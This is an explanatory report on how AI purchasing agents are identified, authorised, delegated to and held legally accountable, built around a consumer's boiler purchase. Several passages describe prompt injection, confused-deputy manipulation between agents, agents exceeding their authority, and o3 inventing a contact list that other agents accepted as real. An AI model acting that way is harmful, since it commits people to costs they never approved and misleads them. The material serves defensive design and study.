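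The original version has three kinds of mandate. If Maria is present, she signs a cart mandate with the exact items and price. The merchant also signs the cart, so neither side can quietly change the price later. If she wants the agent to buy something while she is away, she signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

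Visa and Mastercard announced schemes of their own in 2025. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, agents sign their web requests so that a shop can tell a recognised agent from an unknown bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token that belongs to a particular agent. These schemes help a shop decide whether to let an agent use its site and a bank decide whether to pay. The shop's software must support them, so Maria benefits only if the company that provides the installer's booking page has added that support.

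A cart mandate would help Maria if the cart listed every charge. She would see "boiler and installation, $2,800" and "maintenance, 24 payments of $25", and she could refuse to sign. But if the maintenance plan appears only in the terms behind a link, she would be signing a cart that shows only the $2,800. An intent mandate with a limit of $3,000 has the same weakness, and Maria isn't present at the purchase to follow the link. In either case the installer could produce strong evidence that she approved the price, which might make it harder for her to dispute the maintenance payments.

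Existing consumer protection may matter more than any of these protocols for now. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports on a conference where the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that credit card rules currently provide the legal protection against fraudulent online purchases by agents. Frances Zelazny of the identity company Prove replied that cards aren't strongly bound to a person's identity. Mandates could provide some of that binding. They would help Maria less, because her installer was real and the card charge was within her limit.

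### Four claims behind one valid token

A request to a booking system involves four separate claims, and the evidence for each is different. Accepting a token does not establish that everything about the request is in order.

| Claim | What a valid token can show | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This software acted. | The request came with a particular agent's credential. | Someone may have copied the credential or changed the model behind it. |
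| It acted for Maria. | Maria's account approved the agent. | Someone else may have been using her account. |
| It stayed within its permission. | The request matched the written scope. | The scope may be too broad, or the check may miss a cost. |
| Maria wanted this act. | At most, that she approved a description of it. | She may not have read the description, or it may have left something out. |

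PocketOS's hosting company could tell that the token belonged to its customer and allowed deletion. It couldn't tell from the token whether an employee or an agent was using it, and nobody had wanted the deletion. In Maria's case, the first three claims could all be true, with only the fourth in dispute.

An agent's identifier can stay the same while the agent changes, which weakens the first claim. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, uses the term "identity drift" for when an agent gains new abilities but the systems it deals with continue to give it the same trust and authorization. Also, if a thousand copies of an agent share one identifier, the log can't show which of them accepted the boiler offer.

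Eichholtzer rated how well existing public infrastructure can support claims like these when an agent deals with a government service. National ID systems are strong at establishing who approved an action, but she rated evidence of whom the agent is acting for as partial and proof that someone may represent a company as weak. A way to confirm that a specific action falls within the agent's authority is still "to be built".

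She also listed what a grant of authority should record: the parties, the permitted acts, the limits, whether the grant is still valid, whether the agent may pass it on, and whether one person can act alone or several must act together. If Maria co-owned the house and the other owner also had to agree, her token would need to record that both must act together.

iProov, a company that sells face verification, has released open-source software for the fourth claim. Its Human Approval and Presence Specification asks for evidence that an agent can't easily supply, such as a live face. Dominic Forrest, the company's chief technology officer, argues that if a service receives only a password or a passkey, it can't know whether the person or the agent gave the approval. This probably overstates the case against passkeys, which usually require a fingerprint, a face or a PIN on the user's own device.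 It applies better when the agent controls that device.

A live face scan would show that Maria was there when someone approved the offer, but not that she had noticed the maintenance plan. Yan's participants often approved travel insurance that nobody had asked for, and a face scan would have recorded each of those approvals as genuine.

Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two coalitions want logs to clearly distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did. A useful log would therefore keep Maria's original instruction, the exact text she saw when she approved, and the full terms the agent accepted. With only the token, an investigator would find a valid permission for $3,000 and a charge for $2,800.

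### Where the standards stand

The most visible public effort in the United States is a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). Booth and colleagues opened it in February 2026 with a concept paper in which they asked, among other things, how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. Biometric Update puts the number at about 650, most with dozens of pages of attachments.

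The project was originally going to start with agents inside organisations, but the NCCoE has now decided to look at consumer uses as well. These are harder because a shop has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent, and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer if they share a password. NIST says the secure method also has to be the easy one, or people will keep sharing credentials.

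Booth published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) with three co-authors on 27 October. It sets out ten tenets for both enterprise and consumer systems. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, the tenets together require the following:

- Each agent has an accountable identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for.
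- Others can trace it back to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved as the stakes rise.
- The rules on what an agent may do stay separate from the agent's own decisions about what to try.
- A tamper-evident record, which the agent can't alter, shows what it did.

Stopping a confused deputy takes several of these measures together, including delegation, least privilege, rules kept separate from the agent, and access decisions that always give the same answer to the same request. In Maria's case, the booking system should check her limit itself and ignore the agent's assurance that the offer complies. That system belongs to the installer, though, so the seller would still be the one checking her limit.

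NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. The project is supposed to close the gap through laboratory demonstrations and a practice guide with working examples. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the center has released a summary of the comments on the concept paper and now takes feedback continuously. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies have used in place of "AI" since an executive order in September 2026, so it doesn't refer to a more advanced kind of agent.

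Much of the technical detail comes from other bodies, mainly the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, and the OpenID Foundation. NIST names several pieces of work that extend the system in Maria's example:

| Work | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (IETF) | Ways to identify a running program as it works across different systems |
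| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (IETF draft) | A way for an application to use a person's existing sign-in to obtain a token for another service |
| Transaction Tokens (IETF draft) | A record of who authorized a request that travels with it from one system to the next |
| AuthZEN Authorization API (OpenID Foundation) | A common way for a service to ask a separate rules system whether to allow a request |

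Transaction Tokens matter most when one agent passes work to another. The FIDO Alliance, whose standards underlie passkeys, is also looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity. These would suit Maria's case well, but NIST says the work is in its early phases.

The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that people and agents expect detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has only just started a group on trust and identity for people and AI agents. The group's first in-person meeting is due to begin in Paris on 30 November 2026.

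### Extending old standards or building new ones

The people who responded to NIST disagree about whether to extend these standards or start again. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, says more of them want gradual change.

Recent failures support the case for keeping OAuth rather than replacing it. Shared passwords, forgotten tokens and overly broad permissions caused trouble long before language models, and security engineers already know how to reduce them. PocketOS could have avoided losing its database without a new theory of agent identity, if its token had been limited to the job it was created for and its hosting service had made that limit easy to set. Replacing OAuth would also mean persuading thousands of companies to support something new while their customers' agents are already trying to connect.

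Aegis Labs (2026) argues in its response to NIST that existing systems recognise people and service accounts (the accounts that ordinary programs use), but that AI agents are neither. It proposes a third class with its own authorization model. Aegis Labs isn't neutral, since it has written specifications for such a system, but its objection is sound because knowing that a request comes from Maria's agent reveals little about what the agent will do next.

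Kantara's experience gives this some support. Its working group planned to extend an existing framework for digital identity risks to AI agents, but concluded that agents needed a separate one. Agents can appear without any standard process for issuing credentials, last for seconds or indefinitely, and be copied. But a separate risk framework may not require separate protocols, since short-lived tokens and individual identifiers already address several of the risks it lists.

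For the first three claims, extending OAuth seems better than creating a new protocol. OAuth can already carry the agent's identity, the user's identity and a detailed scope. The main difficulty is getting services to issue and check them properly, and a new protocol would face the same difficulty while starting with fewer users.

Neither camp has a good answer to the fourth claim. A new class of identity wouldn't show the installer whether Maria wanted a maintenance plan, and a better OAuth token would show it only if someone had asked her. The installer could ask her himself before ordering the boiler, in a short message that gives the full $3,400. This would need no new standard, but he has little reason to do it unless the law would make him lose money if she hadn't confirmed.

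## Passing authority on and dealing with unknown agents

Maria's token covers only her own agent. When that agent uses a second agent to find installers, it has to pass on part of its authority, and an installer may deal with a program Maria has never heard of.

### What each link may hold

Suppose Maria allows her agent to search for installers, request quotes and accept one offer of up to $3,000. Her agent asks a second agent only to search and request quotes. The company that runs the second agent lets it search, request quotes and sell customers' details to advertisers. On Maria's behalf, the second agent should be able to do only what Maria, her agent and the company all allow, which is to search and request quotes. Adding another agent to the chain can narrow these permissions but can't widen them. If the permissions set different limits on amounts or time, the lowest amount and the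 earliest expiry apply.

In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for agents' permissions, a delegator can pass on all of its authority, part of it, or authority that applies only under stated conditions. It can also limit how many times that authority can be passed on. A limit of one would let Maria's agent hire the second agent but stop the second agent from hiring a third.

Narrowing works only if software can tell which of two scopes is smaller. A $2,000 limit is plainly within a $3,000 limit, but it is unclear whether "book a survey" is within "request quotes" if the surveyor charges $90. *Overlaying Governance* leaves such comparisons to each field. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, the services that receive tokens have no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes, so they can't automatically reject a link that widens the scope.

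### How token exchange records the chain

RFC 8693, the 2020 OAuth extension that added the "actor" part of a token, also describes how to exchange one token for another. The second agent sends an authorization server its own credential with the token it received from Maria's agent. The server returns a new token that names Maria as the subject and the second agent as the current actor, with Maria's agent nested inside as an earlier actor.

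The standard tells services to base access decisions on the token's main contents and the current actor, and to treat the earlier actors in this record as information only. It also doesn't ensure that the new scope is smaller. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that a program may request and receive a wider scope than an intermediary in the chain held. The standard lets the server refuse such a request but doesn't require it to.

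Inside one company, a single server can log every exchange. But suppose the second agent's company runs its own server, which accepts the token from Maria's provider and issues a new one for the installer's system. The installer can check that company's signature, but nobody else has signed the history inside the token. If the server left Maria's agent out of that history or added an agent that was never involved, the signature would still be valid. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a draft extension, would give the installer separately signed evidence of each earlier step.

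Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose rules for preserving and checking the path from one exchange to the next. Their June 2026 revision offers six versions, some of which reveal only part of the path or only the current actor. A company might prefer one of those limited versions because a full chain would show the installer which suppliers the company uses. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, identifies a more basic gap, which is that organisations have no consistent way to represent who is acting for whom. These documents are drafts, so an installer can't count on any of them yet.

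Other designs build the whole delegation chain into the token. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), each token carries a scope, a stated purpose, an expiry time and a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous token, so nobody can replace an earlier link unnoticed. *AIP* (2026) combines identity, narrowed authority and origin in one chain. It notes that Tomašev and colleagues had proposed tokens that narrow authority but published no protocol for them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that such proposals largely agree on preserving the chain and narrowing authority at each step, but it calls this an intuition shared by a few early sources rather than a settled consensus.

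### Failures within a valid scope

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a failure that narrowing authority doesn't prevent. A compiler, a program that translates other programs, had permission to write to a system directory so it could record usage statistics. The directory also held the billing file. A user told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it failed to distinguish its own authority from the user's.

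The second agent could exploit Maria's agent in the same way. It is only allowed to search and request quotes, but it can tell Maria's agent that the customer has chosen an offer and wants it accepted today. If Maria's agent complies, the acceptance carries a valid token, even though every scope in the chain is as narrow as it should be. Reid and colleagues consider language models particularly susceptible because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind a request. They recommend checking at every privileged action that the principal has authorized it. Hardy's remedy was to require whoever requests an action to supply the permission for it, which the second agent could not do.

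Text can also mislead an agent when no other agent has made a request. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* explains that the model may mistake the material for instructions. Prompt injection attacks exploit this confusion. Reid and colleagues cite a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that found 506 attempted injections in 72 hours.

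A delegation chain makes such an attack harder to notice. The second agent might read a dishonest installer's page and summarise it for Maria's agent, which can accept offers but never sees the page. One defence is to have untrusted pages read and paraphrased by an agent that has no power to act. A hidden instruction then can't trigger an action directly, but the paraphrase may still favour the dishonest installer.

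Text doesn't have to be malicious to lead an agent to exceed its authority. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a university lab whose main agent did so after reading routine content. The agent had instructions to ask before doing anything uncertain, but also to be resourceful before asking. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of agents that overstep, uses two malicious triggers, and the rest are pressures an agent can meet in ordinary work.

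Permitted steps can also add up to something the principal didn't want. If Maria's agent may accept any offer under $3,000, it could accept a boiler for $2,800, a flue for $900 and a water filter for $700, committing her to $4,400 even though each offer is under the limit. A running total would catch the overspending, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that token exchange doesn't take account of what an agent has already done or restrict combinations of permitted acts.

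Software has more trouble detecting a gradual change of purpose. Suppose Maria's agent asks for reliable installers, and the second agent takes "reliable" to mean that a firm offers long-term maintenance. Maria's agent then chooses the firm at the top of the list. Each step is permitted and fairly reasonable, and together they could explain how Maria ended up with the maintenance plan. A *SentinelAgent* token includes a stated purpose to catch such departures, but a maintenance plan is so close in meaning to a boiler replacement that a comparison might well miss the difference.

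### What a policy algebra can guarantee

A formal system can at least prove that passing authority on never enlarges it. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for combining two agents' policies. The table applies the main rules to two invented policies.

| Part of the policy | Maria's agent | Second agent | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
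| Security level | High | Medium | High |
| Actions | Search, request quotes, accept an offer | Search, request quotes, post reviews | Search, request quotes |
| Data | Address, boiler photos | Address, phone number | Address |
| Budget | $3,000 | $500 | $500 |
| Human approval | Required | Not required | Required |
| Records to keep | All quotes | The time of each message | Both |

Tripathi and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as strict as each original and no stricter than the two together require. They prove this separately for each part of the policy. For example, the intersection of two action lists can't contain an action that either list lacks, and the smaller of two budgets can't exceed either one.

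Taking the smaller budget can still allow overspending when an agent hires several others. If Maria's agent has $3,000 and hires two agents that may each spend up to $5,000, each gets $3,000 under this rule, for a total of $6,000. Tripathi and colleagues therefore add that the amounts an agent hands out, plus whatever it keeps, must not exceed what it has left. Maria's agent could give one agent $1,000 and the other $1,500 and keep $500. The software has to reserve each amount in one indivisible step, or two agents working at once could claim the same dollars.

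The guarantees hold only if the system has the facts right. Tripathi and colleagues express this as an upper bound:

P(unsafe act allowed) ≤ P(facts wrong) + P(unsafe act allowed, given that the facts are right).

Their theorems concern only the last term. If the system misses the maintenance plan, it will apply every rule correctly and still allow the acceptance. The theorems also don't show that the policy contains all the limits Maria wanted.

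Tripathi and colleagues tested the algebra on 1,936 actions, 842 of which violated a policy. Their system stopped or restricted 94.8% of the violations, compared with 67.1% for a system that checked only users' roles and lists of permitted tools. It also interfered with more legitimate actions (4.2% compared with 2.1%) and completed fewer tasks (86.9% compared with 90.7%). It caught all 104 attempts to get around a strict policy by passing work to an agent with a looser one, as the proofs predict, but only 34 of 43 attempts to escape a restricted computing environment. Most of its misses across the whole test came from missing or wrong information, such as mislabelled documents.

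Tripathi and colleagues designed the test around their own rules, which favours their system. Of the system's 798 interventions, 121 were requests for human approval, which protect nobody if the person approves without reading them. The system is also meant for a company platform that checks every action, and no such platform checks the actions of both Maria's agent and a second agent from another company.

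### Taking authority back

Suppose Maria changes her mind just after her agent has received a token valid for ten minutes. If services check only the token's signature and expiry, an agent that acts twice a second can act 10 × 60 × 2 = 1,200 more times. An agent that edits a company's records could therefore make 1,200 changes that its principal no longer wants. Reducing the token's life to 30 seconds would cut this to 60.

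A chain can lengthen the delay. If the second agent exchanges the token for a fresh ten-minute one just before it expires, it can carry on for almost 20 minutes after Maria's decision, enough for nearly 2,400 acts. A server can prevent this by never issuing a token that outlasts the one it came from. Reid and colleagues warn that shutting down a supervising agent can leave the agents it launched running unsupervised, so the shutdown signal has to travel down the chain too.

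Instead of waiting for authority to expire, a system can check whether it is still valid at the time of use. Each time *AgentCap* (2026) verifies a chain, it checks every link from the last token back to the first. It confirms that each link is correctly signed, narrows the authority passed on and has not been revoked, and it never relies on an earlier verification. *Provable Authority* (2026) also checks current status, then reserves the amount against both the per-transaction and overall limits and issues a single-use credential.

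Within one platform, frequent checks seem practical. The system that Tripathi and colleagues tested took a median of 71 milliseconds to decide on an action. Between organisations, a live check depends on a service that everyone can reach. If that service goes down, the installer has to either turn away valid customers or risk accepting withdrawn authority. Reid and colleagues add that there is no reliable way to announce a credential's withdrawal without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check it. The usual substitute, a credential that expires quickly, suits long-running agents badly. A reasonable compromise for Maria would be to rely on expiry for searches and require a live check before any acceptance or payment.

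Even a quick update to an agent's authority doesn't help if the agent never checks for it. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company mistakenly authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on computer hardware, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal for more than $10,000.

### Agents with no common owner

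Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings (one organisation, a shared framework and the open internet), and the setting also determines who can step in when something goes wrong.

| Setting | What trust rests on | Maria's case | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Provenance, since one body deploys every agent | Her agent's supplier also runs the second agent. | The supplier can change or stop both agents. |
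| Shared framework | An agreement and someone who enforces it | Both agents' companies have joined the same marketplace. | Each company controls its own agent, and the marketplace can suspend either. |
| Open internet | Verification, or there is no trust | Her agent finds the second agent online. | Her side controls only its own agent, and anything more needs collective action. |

Knowing an agent's provenance tells us who runs it but doesn't guarantee that the agent is right. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment, AI Village, in which OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

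Reid and colleagues suggest that members of a shared framework agree on definitions of phrases such as "place order" and "authorise payment", and that both agents send a structured statement of the deal's terms before either commits. Such a statement would have exposed the maintenance plan if it listed every charge. The framework could also impose a cooling-off period, during which Maria could cancel.

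Reid and colleagues advise against judging unknown agents on the open internet by their behavior, because evidence accumulates only over many dealings and a dishonest agent can easily manipulate it. They recommend assuming that any unknown agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. Current models don't naturally make this assumption. Reid and colleagues cite research in which adding one persuasive, hostile agent to a group debate reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

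### When a bad agent can start again

A reputation system tries to make observed behaviour more useful by pooling many customers' experience. A simple score is

(successes + 1) / (trials + 2).

This extends Maria's estimate, which covered only clean trials, to records that include failures. An agent with four successes and eight failures scores 5/14, or 0.36, while a new agent with no record scores 1/2, or 0.5. Any agent with more failures than successes can therefore raise its score by starting over under a new name.

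The system could instead give newcomers a lower starting score. If the score were (successes + 1) / (trials + 5), a new agent would score 0.2 and the agent with eight failures 0.29, so the latter would no longer gain by starting again under a new name. But an honest newcomer would need 15 successes in a row to reach 0.8, compared with three under the original formula. An agent with one success and eight failures would score 0.14 and would still gain by doing so.

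Friedman and Resnick showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that some cooperation is inevitably lost when people can change their names for free. In their model, members of a large group meet at random and choose whether to cooperate. Much of the cooperation survives if established members treat newcomers badly until they have "paid their dues". Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation.

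An operator can also use new names to praise an old one. If the agent that scored 0.36 invents 30 customers who each report a success, its score under the original formula rises to 35/44, or 0.80. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Identities are certainly cheap on Moltbook, where, according to Reid and colleagues, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. (Running many agents isn't fraud in itself.)

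In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Cheng and Friedman treated reports as links in a network of identities. They proved that a scoring rule can't resist false identities if it uses only the pattern of links and treats all identities alike. Roughly, a cheat could copy the whole network using false identities, and the rule would have to give the copy of the best-rated agent the same score as the original.

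A rule can resist the attack if it starts from identities Maria already trusts and extends trust outwards from them. Thirty invented customers then add nothing unless someone she trusts, directly or through others, vouches for them. However, Maria must already trust someone, and the rule can't help her identify an honest agent with no connections.

Reid and colleagues note that language models give praise too much weight when summarising agents' reports about one another. A reputation system would therefore have to reward negative reports as well as resist false identities, and Reid and colleagues know of none in use that does both.

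### Deposits, certificates and legal names

A marketplace could require a deposit that an operator loses if its agent is caught cheating. If the operator gains *g* by cheating and the chance of getting caught is *p*, a deposit *D* deters cheating only when *pD* is greater than *g*. If the second agent's operator earns a hidden commission of $200 and customers discover one such commission in ten, the deposit has to exceed $2,000. It has to be larger if the operator can cheat many customers before anyone notices. Requiring a deposit for every identity would also make it expensive to invent 30 customers.

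But deposits exclude honest operators who can't afford to tie up the money, a problem Friedman and Resnick also saw with entry fees. Someone also has to decide whether an agent cheated. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* describes how a shared ledger could hold deposits and keep a tamper-evident record, but acknowledges that a ledger can't determine whether an agent's reasoning was correct or its findings were true. If the second agent left out a better installer that paid no commission, the record would show only the three installers it returned.

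Certification lets an honest newcomer earn some trust before it has any customers. However, the certificate covers only the tested version, and testing fees favour large suppliers. Reid and colleagues say that agent credentials also lack a widely trusted issuer. The closest precedent they find is Let's Encrypt, which helped make encrypted websites nearly universal by issuing free, automated certificates. But those certificates confirm only that someone controls a web address, which is far easier to check than whether an agent searches honestly.

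Tying every agent to a verified person or company is the most direct answer to false identities. Reports from 30 agents with the same owner could count as one, and the owner couldn't escape a bad record by renaming an agent. But the checks usually rest on government documents, phone numbers or payment cards, which not everyone has, and Reid and colleagues doubt that such checks scale easily. The checks could also link a person's name to every agent she sends to ask about a divorce or an illness. And company names are little better than pseudonyms in places where anyone can set up a company cheaply.

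Friedman and Resnick proposed a middle course, in which each person gets one free pseudonym and cannot replace it. An issuer checks each person's identity, but cryptography prevents it from learning which pseudonym they receive. A bad record then stays with its owner without revealing who that is. This might be enough for an agent that only finds installers for Maria, since her own agent can check their licences, but not for one that accepts offers or holds her money, because she can't sue someone she knows only by a pseudonym.

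## Whether the agent's agreement binds its principal

After the installer fits the boiler, Maria finds a $25 monthly charge on her invoice. She tells him she never agreed to it, and he replies that her agent did. A lawyer would ask whether software can make a contract that no person reviews, whether the agent's acceptance counts as Maria's act, and whether she can undo it. About 25 years ago, American lawmakers answered the first question but left much of the rest to older rules about human agents and mistakes.

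### Contracts that no person has read

The main American source is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has enacted. Under Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, which enacts section 14 of the model, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. A person and an electronic agent can also form one. It therefore doesn't matter whether the installer confirmed Maria's booking himself or left it to his website.

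Section 2 defines an electronic agent broadly enough to include Maria's. The drafters had in mind simpler programs that could act only as programmed. But in their official comments they also anticipated software that could learn from experience and write its own instructions, and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule with a condition. Under U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The definition of an electronic agent, which OpenJurist reproduces, depends on whether a person reviewed the action at the time, so the rule would still apply if Maria read her agent's log every Sunday. But E-SIGN doesn't explain when an action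 is attributable to someone, so whether the acceptance was Maria's depends on other law.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model trade laws, approved one on automated contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide for countries enacting it (UNCITRAL, 2025). Article 5 protects contracts that no person reviewed, much as UETA does. The Model Law also expressly covers systems that may respond differently to the same input, as language models do. It has no legal force until a country enacts it.

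These rules remove only one objection to the contract. A court can still refuse to enforce it because of fraud, mistake or a breach of consumer law, and ordinary contract law determines its terms. American courts generally hold online buyers to terms only if the buyers had reasonable notice of them and did something to show agreement. Judges have assessed notice by what a person would see on the screen, such as the size and colour of a link. An agent might read a clause in tiny grey type that Maria would have missed, and it is unclear whether the agent's reading would count as notice to her. She would have a simpler argument against the terms if the installer's site had stopped her or her agent from saving or printing them, because UETA makes such a record unenforceable against its recipient.

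### Whose acceptance it was

Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. Under the official comments, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent, which the comments call a tool. Their example is a computer that orders goods when stock levels fall within set limits. Maria's agent arguably went outside its limits, so the example doesn't quite cover her case. Even if a record is attributable to a person, its legal effect still depends on the circumstances.

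Under Article 7 of the Model Law, an automated action is attributed according to the procedure the parties have agreed. If they haven't agreed on one, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. UNCITRAL suggests considering who deployed the system, who controls how it operates, who benefits, what the contract is for and what is customary in the trade. The supplier controls much of how Maria's agent works, but Maria set it to work and got the boiler. A court would very probably attribute the acceptance to her.

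Businesses can settle some of this in advance by agreement. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms that the European Law Institute has yet to approve. Maria and a local installer are unlikely to have such an agreement.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Jake Moffatt had relied on the airline's chatbot, which said that customers could claim a reduced fare for bereaved travellers within 90 days of buying a ticket. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

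The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights that should have cost $979.48, so the tribunal awarded the difference of $650.88, plus interest and fees. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

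The case gives the installer limited help against Maria. It came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind courts, and it concerned careless misinformation, not whether software had accepted a contract. And the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a chatbot on its own website, whereas Maria uses an agent that another company supplies.

Maria would be in a better position if a chatbot on the installer's site had told her agent that she would pay $2,800 in total. The installer would probably be responsible for that statement even if another page described the maintenance plan, because the tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a website against another. A future tribunal might expect more checking from a customer whose agent can read the whole site in seconds.

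### How a human agent would bind Maria

If a property manager had accepted the offer, American courts would apply the law of agency. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised that law in its 2006 Restatement (Third) of Agency. A restatement isn't legislation, but courts often follow it. Under its rules, the manager's acceptance could bind Maria through actual authority, apparent authority or ratification.

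The manager has actual authority to do something if he reasonably believes, from what Maria has said or done towards him, that she wants him to do it. This includes steps that are necessary or incidental to the job, so he could agree to have the old boiler taken away even though she never mentioned removal. The maintenance plan is harder to justify because the boiler works without one, and most people would take "at most $3,000" to cover everything Maria would owe. He would have a better argument for the plan if the warranty required regular servicing.

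According to FindLaw's *Legal Issues in Contracting on the Internet*, apparent authority exists if a party's own conduct makes it reasonable for a third person to believe that the agent acts for that party. If Maria had written to the installer, "My manager handles everything to do with the house," her private limit of $3,000 probably wouldn't protect her. The manager can't create apparent authority by claiming to have it.

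Maria can ratify an unauthorised act by approving it afterwards, either expressly or through conduct such as paying the monthly charge after reading the invoice. The act then binds her as if she had authorised it from the start. But she generally doesn't ratify a deal without knowing its important facts, so using the boiler before she learned of the plan wouldn't commit her to it.

She also can't ratify only the part of a transaction she likes. If the boiler and maintenance plan form one contract, she has to approve or reject both. If they are separate contracts, she can keep the boiler and reject the plan. Either way, she should object as soon as she sees the charge, because the installer may reasonably take silence and continued payment as approval.

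### Software as a tool or as an agent

These rules assume that the agent is a person. Under the Restatement, agency requires the principal and the agent to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Software cannot legally agree to this, so the Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents.

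Some rules of agency law are also hard to apply to AI agents. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed. A court can't rely on questioning a language model about this as it would a witness, because the model's answer might not reveal why it accepted the offer. A human agent who claims authority he lacks may have to compensate the third party, which software can't do.

A court could treat the agent as Maria's tool. The acceptance would then be her own act, as if she had clicked the button, and she could avoid the contract only through an ordinary contract defence such as fraud or mistake. Alternatively, a court could apply the rules for human agents by analogy and ask whether Maria authorised the acceptance or led the installer to believe she had.

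The two readings give the same result if the agent buys a plain boiler for $2,800. They can give different results if the agent exceeds a limit the installer doesn't know about. Under the tool reading, Maria owes $3,400 unless she can prove a defence. Under the agency reading, the installer generally has to prove that the agent had authority, and Maria's private limit helps her case unless her own conduct misled him.

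The difference is larger if a hidden instruction on a website causes the agent to order a $9,000 heat pump. If the law treats the agent as a tool, Maria is responsible for the order unless she can establish a defence. Under agency rules, she would probably owe the seller nothing if nothing she said or did gave it reason to think she had authorised the purchase.

The readings may often give the same result, because giving an agent a card and a signed token is itself conduct that sellers can rely on. Agency rules work less well if Maria has given the agent her password, because the installer then thinks he is dealing with Maria herself and has no belief about an agent's authority. A court would probably still hold her to an ordinary purchase, most simply by treating the software as her tool.

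The official comments to UETA and the Restatement support the tool reading. UNCITRAL also describes automated systems as tools without a will of their own, though the Model Law doesn't displace agency law. An American court will therefore probably start from the tool reading, but no court appears to have decided whether a purchase by a language-model agent binds the user when the agent exceeded its instructions. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* treats the enforceability of an AI tool's transactions as a basic legal question and begins with the electronic transactions statutes. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shops through customers' accounts, but that dispute mainly concerns whether the agent may use Amazon's site.

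### Whose knowledge counts

Maria could argue that she mistakenly thought she was buying only a boiler. American courts are usually reluctant to cancel a contract when only one party was mistaken. She has a better chance if the installer caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. But if software handled both sides of the deal, the court has to decide whose knowledge matters.

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the best-known case on this point. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded through its own program. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* (2021) explains that a serious error in the exchange's software gave B2C2 a windfall. The program sold Ether for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued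 that the trades were invalid because the traders on the other side had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about.

According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, the trial court accepted that those traders honestly believed the exchange had safeguards against such trades. To establish what B2C2 knew, the court examined what the programmer who wrote the relevant part of its software knew and intended. He had included extreme prices for times when the exchange had too few orders, but the court did not find that he meant to exploit other people's mistakes.

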